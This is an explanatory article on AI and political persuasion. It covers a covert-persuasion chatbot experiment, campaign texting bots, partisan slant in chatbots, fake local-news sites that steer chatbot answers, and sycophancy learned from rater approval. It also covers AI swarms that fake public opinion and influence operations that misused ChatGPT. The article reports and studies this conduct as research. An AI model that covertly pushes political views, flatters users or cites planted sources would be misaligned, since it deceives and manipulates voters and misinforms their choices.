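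For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. This method, called stealth persuasion, slips arguments into conversations about other topics. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 people from those groups also had one overt conversation, which was openly about basic income and argued against their view.

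The chatbot's secret instruction was to add one or two sentences about basic income when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. If Nadia had asked for help with her household budget, she might have got the budget and a brief remark that some people want the government to pay everyone a regular income.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income, an issue on which persuasion should have been easy. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

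Even so, after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot had brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by an average of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect of stealth persuasion and no sign that it was building up.

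The estimated effect on the share of people who would vote for a basic income is less precise. Stealth persuasion shifted that share by about 1 percentage point, but the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. This part of the experiment therefore can't rule out a shift of 3 points, which would be important in a real referendum.

### Why the stealth arguments did so little

If low exposure were the whole explanation, people who encountered the arguments would have moved about as far as people who had the overt conversation. The secret instruction raised the share of people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, which is lower than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side. If the instruction had no effect on people who never saw such an argument, the whole average shift of 0.034 SD came from about half the group. Velez and colleagues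 therefore estimated that these people moved 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Low exposure explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap.

The shortness of the arguments probably explains part of the rest. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. More frequent mentions didn't make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

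Timing also makes the tenfold gap look bigger than it is, because the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks before. Among people whose conversations had given the AI an opening to raise the arguments in the final 24 hours, the estimated shift for those who saw them was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the overt effect. These people weren't a random sample, so this is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but cancelled it when the stealth effect turned out so small.

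In an earlier test on the same platform, such effects faded over nine weeks. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

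### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, with differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send fewer messages during the experiment, but unlike ordinary customers, they were paid for their conversations and so had a reason to stay.

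Participants found the overt chatbot far more biased and pushy than the stealth one, but it still persuaded them about ten times as much. Noticing that a chatbot is designed to change their minds doesn't seem to give people much protection. Users' suspicion is more of a commercial problem for the company. To have a larger effect, the company would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder, and users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice either change.

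The experiment could overstate or understate the effect in practice. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, and real users aren't paid or given suggested topics that create openings for persuasion. But the chatbot's instruction to persuade was deliberately restrained, and a determined company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or steer its web searches towards biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the stealth phase, and the researchers had told them they might see persuasive material. The results are good evidence that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions has little effect, but weaker evidence about what a company could do with years of control over the whole product.

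### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A chatbot has the best opportunity to persuade when its user raises politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of them were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. The much broader category of conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%.

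Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found similar results in data from April and May. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of US conversations and ranked 66th out of 189 topics, about the same as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the small share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

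These are shares of conversations rather than of users, so they can make political use look rarer than it is. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week has about 520 conversations a year, and if 0.51% of them are about elections, that is two or three. Most regular users could therefore have a conversation about elections before they vote, although a few enthusiasts probably have most of them.

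Claude's users may also differ from other chatbot users. In April 2026 surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, only about 4% of US adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Users of more popular chatbots may discuss politics more or less often.

### Campaigns that text voters

Political campaigns can't wait for voters to start the conversation. In the 2026 midterms, some of them used AI to text voters. One vendor, Convos, sends mass texts and hopes that people reply. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* explains that its chatbots learn from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. In almost all cases a human writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone answers, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

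CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to reach more voters than his staff and volunteers could. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

Few voters have a long conversation with a political chatbot. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the vendor Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That works out to 0.5 to 2% of the people contacted. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Reply rates can be even lower: *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions a campaign in which only 1.7%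 of the targeted voters replied.

These figures measure replies, which can come from people who already support the candidate. The short format may also remove much of AI's advantage. Convos advises campaigns and their bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, whereas AI's lead over human debaters came from 300-word messages full of facts.

Phone calls might suit AI better than texts, since a caller can say much more. In April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were on the horizon (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

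### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Political campaigns generally struggle to persuade people. Velez and colleagues compare the effect of their stealth chatbot, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. The advertising estimate comes from 59 experiments by the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020), who found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Kalla, who also worked on the stealth experiment, and David Broockman had earlier analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal effects on people's choice of candidate.

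A new method therefore doesn't have to be very powerful to be useful to a campaign, only better or cheaper than the alternatives. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is attractive to a campaign manager, but it is much smaller than the very low cost of generating the text would suggest, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

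### A calculation with reach and fading

A simple multiplication combines the three steps. Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with an AI, it moves their attitudes by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and 14% of that shift remains on election day. The 14% is the share of AI's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found after 5 to 10 months. The average shift across all voters is then:

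0.05 × 10 × 0.14 = 0.07 percentage points

The 5% is invented, and the other two numbers come from conditions that may not apply to a real campaign, so the table varies each of the three.

| Example | Voters reached | Initial shift (pp) | Share remaining | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10 | 14% | 0.07 |
| Reach closer to that of campaign texts | 1% | 10 | 14% | 0.014 |
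| Four times the reach | 20% | 10 | 14% | 0.28 |
| Passing mentions with a small effect | 5% | 2 | 14% | 0.014 |
| Conversations a month before the vote | 5% | 10 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Conversations on election day | 5% | 10 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Wide reach a month before the vote | 20% | 10 | 36% | 0.72 |

If the same conversations take place on election day instead of the previous winter, seven times as much of their effect remains when people vote.

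These results are average shifts on an attitude scale, not forecasts of votes. In the first example, 50,000 of every million voters had the conversation. They are on average 1.4 points more favourable on election day, but most of them were never close to changing sides. If the conversation moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 500 votes would switch and the margin would change by 1,000. The 1% is another guess, and the change in the margin depends heavily on it.

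The multiplication also assumes that the voters an AI reaches are typical. Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are usually the hardest to change. The calculation also assumes that only one side uses the technology. If both campaigns had equally good chatbots and reached similar voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

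### Calm or concern

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that persuasive messages must compete in a crowded information environment, that political views are hard to change, and that people will discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and media they distrust. He worries more that governments, parties and the media will erode trust in themselves by using AI carelessly. If people come to believe that AI is deciding elections, that could damage democracy even if they are wrong.

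The point about attention is strong, and the figures on exposure, usage and text replies all support it. The claim that people will discount what chatbots say is weaker. In the experiments, many people changed their minds after talking to a chatbot that argued against their views, including one they recognised as biased.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping mass opinion. But he cites a covert study on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Accounts run by GPT-4o seem to have changed more minds there than about 98% of human users did. The people who posted opinions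 were not paid to read the replies, but they had asked for counterarguments, so the study provides little evidence about people who would rather not discuss politics.

Tadepalli looks for effects in the midterm results. He writes that Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the advertising had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but a poor way to look for a small one, because even the largest shift in the table, 0.72 points, would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error. The evidence also concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

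Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect too small to see in national results could still decide a close race. Free Systems makes a related point about the low share of conversations that are political. Facebook executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what users saw, but many people still thought that this small share could affect elections because the platform was so large.

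Close races for minor offices seem the most likely place for this to happen. Voters know little about the candidates, so even a short answer could be most of the information they have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. A chatbot doesn't have to get the attention of someone like her, because she starts the conversation herself. She also has the ballot in front of her, so any effect has hardly any time to fade before she votes.

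## How assistants influence politics without being told to

A chatbot that helps a voter with a ballot has usually not been told which candidate to favour, unlike the chatbots with secret instructions that Velez and colleagues tested. Its answer can still affect the vote. The facts it gives may favour one side, it may agree too readily with what the voter already thinks, or the voter may let it decide.

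### Where a slant comes from

When Nadia asks a chatbot about the congestion charge, a 200-word answer has room for perhaps five of the hundreds of relevant facts. If the chatbot tends to pick facts that favour one side, its answers are slanted even if every statement is true. Nadia can't easily see the slant, because she doesn't know what the answer left out.

Much of the slant seems to come from post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters to more than 40 language models. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. They also compared three models before and after post-training. The models' answers were mostly near the political centre before it, and all three models answered much like strong Democrats afterwards. Post-training includes rewarding the replies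 that human raters prefer and teaching a model which requests to refuse. The comparison can't show which of these caused the shift, or whether any company intended it.

A survey question forces a model to take a side, which most users don't ask it to do. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other models judged the answers to 883 of the questions. Between 64% and 81% of each model's answers were neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6 percentage points for ChatGPT's original answers and by 24 for Mistral Large 3's. The judges agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough.

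A slant can also affect which questions a model refuses to answer. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models refused 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's. Their answers about the benefits of Biden's policies were also longer, averaging 170 words compared with 147 for Trump's. Someone who asked just one of these questions would have had nothing to compare the answer with.

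### Websites that feed chatbots

Many chatbots now search the web and summarise what they find, so anyone who can get a page into the search results can influence the answer without access to the model. In the 2026 midterms, some of those pages came from partisan websites posing as local newspapers, which researchers call pink slime. The news-reliability organisation NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with questions based on recent coverage by 12 such sites. Two of its analysts reported in Politico Magazine's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of the sites. The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8%, and lowest for Grok, at 29.2%. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that the source was partisan.

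NewsGuard chose topics that the sites had covered, so ordinary users probably encounter the sites much less often. Each chatbot answered only about 24 questions, too few to rank the chatbots reliably. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts suspect this is because the left-leaning sites publish more.

A small amount of online material can be enough to influence what an assistant says about candidates. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the most detailed published plan, and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten similar sites, each promoting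 a single Democrat in a competitive race. ChatGPT cited at least one of their articles in about half of NPR's tests, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites. One candidate the sites promoted said she wasn't behind them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. The sites are evidence that someone tried to change what chatbots say about politicians, but not that the politicians were responsible. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write material for chatbots to pick up, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She added that opposition researchers are also trying to make sure bad information about candidates gets found.

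Campaigns have long tried to climb Google's rankings in the same way. But search results list each site by name alongside its competitors, while a chatbot can combine the sites' content into one confident paragraph. In a race that real newspapers barely cover, 16 stories may be most of the available coverage.

### Whether a slant changes opinions

Strongly biased chatbots can change political decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine being a mayor and divide a city's money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants then discussed their choices with a version of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and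 raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

The biased and neutral chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. They differed mainly in which aspects of the decision they emphasised. The conservative version talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal version about a more equal society. About half of the people who talked with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but they seemed to be influenced as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias modestly reduced its influence.

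Instructions like these produce a much stronger bias than most people would meet by accident. Potter and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by having 695 registered voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with Claude, Llama or GPT-4, none of which had been told to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, but the researchers counted even a slight lean towards a candidate as a vote for him, so a neutral voter who moved from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale became a Biden voter. Compared with a control group who wrote down their political thoughts instead, the models moved people towards Biden by only 1.5 to 2.3 points.

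The slant may not have caused even this shift, since the voters may simply have learned more about Biden's policies. Neutral voters did move further when the chatbot's replies favoured Biden more strongly, which suggests that slant had some effect. But some Trump supporters reacted against replies they found obviously left-wing.

The newer experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues separates the effect of a model's natural lean from that of deliberate persuasion. For each of four issues, they picked the models that leaned furthest left and right. Some of the 1,523 participants discussed a policy proposal for three minutes with one of these models, which either behaved naturally or was told to argue its side. Others had a balanced conversation or none. The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Instructions to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

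That is good evidence against a large effect from a single short chat, but it doesn't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over months. A small effect from assistants could matter more than one from a campaign, because rival campaigns partly cancel out, while the popular assistants mostly lean the same way.

People can also change their minds after an ordinary conversation with a model without moving towards the model's own politics. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six models that had no instructions to persuade. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers compared these changes with results from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. Proposals that had gained support in the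 polls also tended to gain support in the chats.

This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people were responding partly to the kind of information that careful discussion brings out. But the six models had very similar effects, so comparing them couldn't reveal a slant they all share. Unlike the polls, the chats didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

### How training rewards agreement

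Sycophancy is the clearest current form of temptation, and it results from a common training method. Human raters choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters choose the more agreeable reply slightly more often, the chatbot learns to agree, even though nobody asked it to.

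Raters do seem to prefer replies that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that before post-training, models rarely abandon a correct answer when challenged without an argument, but that they do afterwards. Training on approval may not be the only cause, since one earlier study found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained this way.

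*Locating Sycophancy* describes another study, in which 11 models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. If Nadia and her neighbour each described the same quarrel to a chatbot, there is a fair chance it would tell both of them they were right.

Assistants can respond differently to political questions depending on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gave different answers to the same political survey when the person asking claimed a different identity. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones in the debates it studied. In a study by Potter and colleagues, 42 Biden supporters said that the chatbot had mostly agreed with them, compared with 6 Trump supporters.

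### What flattery does to a belief

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic AI moves people's attitudes further from the middle of the scale, so if Nadia already opposed the charge, she would oppose it more strongly. They also found that it increases overconfidence, which means being surer than the evidence justifies.

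A person can become overconfident without making any mistake in reasoning. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a perfectly rational user whose assistant chooses examples that fit the user's theory instead of representative ones.

Suppose Nadia thinks two theories are equally likely. Under the first, congestion charges push traffic into side streets in 80% of cities, and under the second, in 20%. She asks a chatbot for examples, and it names three cities where side-street traffic rose. If these cities were a random sample, this result would be 0.8³ / 0.2³ = 64 times as likely under the first theory as under the second, and Nadia should raise her confidence in the first from 50% to 64/65, or about 98%.

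But if the chatbot would have picked three such cities whichever theory was true, its examples are not evidence for either, and she should have stayed at 50%. Every fact was accurate and her arithmetic was correct, but she was wrong about how the chatbot had chosen its examples.

The same paper tested this idea on people who were trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary version of GPT became more confident by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Another group saw random examples that fitted the true rule, including some that contradicted their guesses, and was better at finding the rule. Nobody had a political identity at stake, so the experiment shows that biased examples alone can cause the problem, but not how large the problem is in politics.

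Users may also prefer conversations that mislead them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites an analysis of conversations that had a moderate or high potential to move people towards false beliefs or towards actions that conflict with their own values. Users rated these more highly than conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. A company that trains on such ratings would reward its assistant for conversations that could mislead users.

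*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that sycophancy in voice conversations made people feel that the AI was more aligned with them, especially when it was arguing for a position. Sycophancy didn't have the same extra effect on how persuasive they thought the AI was. People's sense of how hard a chatbot is pushing them may therefore be a poor guide to how far their views have moved.

### Five days with a personalised assistant

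An assistant that remembers its user has more to agree with, so personalisation might make all this worse. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested some of its effects over five days. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about personal relationships, not politics. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and the third group's knew nothing about its user.

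Most changes were similar in all three groups. Day by day, people felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and became readier to follow its advice. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, and at first it made them less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it is off-putting when an unfamiliar chatbot knows a lot about you. In a separate task at the end, people with a personalised chatbot accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the others did. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, although that result came from an exploratory analysis.

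After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people, but not in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire.

Every participant talked with a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of answering the same questions every day. It also provides little evidence on whether personalisation would make political sycophancy worse, because it didn't measure political beliefs. But if people come to prefer a chatbot's advice to a friend's, they may hear less from friends who disagree with them.

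### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

Political advice from chatbots was already fairly common in 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before that year's election.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he wondered whether to share his political principles, ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could research candidates using criteria he chose. He then said that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from Trump's movement. One Senate candidate had published little about immigration,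 and ChatGPT didn't attribute the usual Democratic positions to her without evidence.

Johnson still thought it was "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. The voter would then become more confident without learning much.

The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A wrong registration deadline, for example, could keep someone from voting without changing their opinions.

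In May, Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 36% figure is more informative, because an otherwise accurate answer could fail the broader test for having a partisan lean or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. It is also a high error rate for a tool that people use to check facts. In a poll described by Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, wanted it for fact-checking.

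### What people learn from chatbots

Voters would have found mistakes in other sources too, so these errors don't mean that they would have been better informed without chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with internet search in randomised experiments with 2,858 people. Both increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones, by about the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, in experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

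Someone can still learn several true things from an answer with one error, which helps explain how chatbots can make so many mistakes and still inform people. The subject also matters because crime and vaccines get extensive coverage, while a candidate for county office may get almost none. Equal performance on national issues therefore doesn't guarantee equal performance on a local ballot.

Other experiments are less favourable to chatbots. In research described by Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, people who used ChatGPT gained shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when both had access to the same facts. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* found that people who got their news through GPT-4o thought they had learned more than Google News users did, but were worse at recognising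 misinformation. These results could all be correct, because recognising true statements on a test is easier than explaining an issue or spotting a false claim later. Test scores also don't measure whether the facts people learned all favoured one side.

### When relying on a chatbot replaces judgement

By Scanlon's test, Nadia can rely on a chatbot and still think for herself if she has her own reasons to trust it and weighs its answer against opposing evidence. If she asks which council candidates support the charge and where they said so, she has chosen what matters to her and can open the links. Opening them matters, because a reader would have learned more from a glance at the Kalamazoo Beacon's other stories than from ChatGPT's answer. She could also ask for the best case against the candidate she prefers, which makes it harder for the chatbot to simply agree with her.

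A voter who just asks a chatbot whom to vote for and copies the answer also lets the chatbot determine which issues matter and how to balance them. She may not be able to say what would change her mind. How much people gain from talking to a chatbot also depends on their own effort. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that longer conversations mainly helped users who were already reflective.

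Copying a chatbot's answer isn't always worse than what voters would otherwise do. They have long followed party labels, newspaper endorsements and friends in races they knew nothing about. But a newspaper publishes its endorsement, and readers usually know its politics. A chatbot gives its recommendation in private, so two neighbours who got different ones wouldn't know unless they compared answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes early work by MIT researchers that suggests neighbours may get different recommendations.

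## How AI can fake public opinion

Nadia could check a chatbot's recommendation by finding out what other people think. Suppose she reads the comments under a local newspaper's story about the congestion charge. A father from the next street writes that he opposed it until his daughter got asthma. A retired bus driver grudgingly supports it, and most of the other commenters support it too. Nobody offers much of an argument, but Nadia concludes that her neighbourhood has come to support the charge. If one person is using AI to run most of those accounts, the comments don't show what her neighbours think.

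The comments first change what she thinks other people believe. Her own opinion may follow, partly because other people's views are usually some evidence and partly because disagreeing with most people is uncomfortable. Even if it doesn't, she may decide not to speak against the charge at the council meeting. If enough opponents keep quiet for the same reason, the fake majority will start to look real.

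The father is made up, but a fact-checker would find little to correct, because he makes no checkable claims about traffic or air quality.

### Why independent voices matter

It is often sensible to learn from a crowd. Suppose Nadia is undecided, and thinks her neighbours are slightly better than a coin toss at judging whether the charge would be good for the area. Each has a 60% chance of supporting it if it would be good and a 40% chance if it would be bad. She reads 15 comments in favour and 5 against. Each comment in favour multiplies the odds that the charge is good by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each comment against divides them by 1.5. The ten extra comments in favour therefore multiply the odds by:

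1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

Her confidence should rise from 50% to about 98%. But if one operator wrote 12 of the favourable comments, and would have posted them whether or not the charge was a good idea, those 12 are not evidence. Of the real neighbours who commented, 3 are in favour and 5 are against. The odds are then 1 / 1.5² ≈ 0.44, so her confidence should fall to about 31%. Real commenters also copy each other, so 98% would be too high even without fakes.

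Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, call this kind of false agreement synthetic consensus. They point out that crowds can outperform experts only when people judge independently. They also claim that what peers seem to think changes citizens' opinions more than evidence does. They cite no experiment for this, and the chatbot experiments give some reason to doubt it, since facts persuaded people better than appeals to identity or values. But that evidence is indirect, because a chatbot appealing to someone's values is different from many neighbours appearing to agree.

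### How swarms differ from older bots

Older bot networks mostly used many accounts to post the same message on a fixed schedule, so that a platform's ranking system would treat it as popular. Investigators could catch these networks by looking for accounts whose behaviour was too similar to be a coincidence.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say and how they say it. The accounts adjust to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm could give the father and the bus driver different histories, writing styles and posting habits. The two could disagree about football and still both come round to the charge, without leaving any copied text for an investigator to find.

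Human propagandists could already do this, but only as fast as they could write. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes this partly to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could remove. However, writing faster won't help an operation much if it still mostly reaches the same 1% of users. It would also have to enter conversations that other people read. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do this by mapping social networks and joining communities, but they present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond.

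### Posing as a member of the group

When an outsider argues for the congestion charge, Nadia can dismiss the argument because of who is making it, as her camp may have taught her to do. A fake member of her own camp avoids this defence. Members are also the obvious source on what their camp believes. If a dozen apparent supporters of her party say they have always backed the charge, she comes to believe, wrongly, that people like her support it, and she can change her mind without feeling disloyal. The same method could also make a moderate position look like betrayal.

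It may be reasonable to trust political allies more on political questions, as Rini argues, but only if they really are allies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, predicts that operators could combine names, accents, clothing, religious symbols and political memories to make an invented person pass as a member of a community. Simpler cases have already occurred. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. These accounts were aimed only at the influencer, who could pass the message on to real followers. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, mention a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum.

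### Operations that OpenAI has caught

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get above 2, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The Russian campaign got a 5, the highest rating OpenAI had ever given, and the Iranian one a 4.

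The Russian operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the institute published seems to have been the employees' own research, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors.

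In one of those reports, the operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. Elsewhere the operators claimed successes that weren't theirs, so their reports are poor evidence of their influence.

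The Iranian campaign is more informative about fake crowds because the same people tried two methods. They invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles benefited from the outlets' existing audiences, which the comments lacked. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years.

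People ran both campaigns, so neither was a swarm. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

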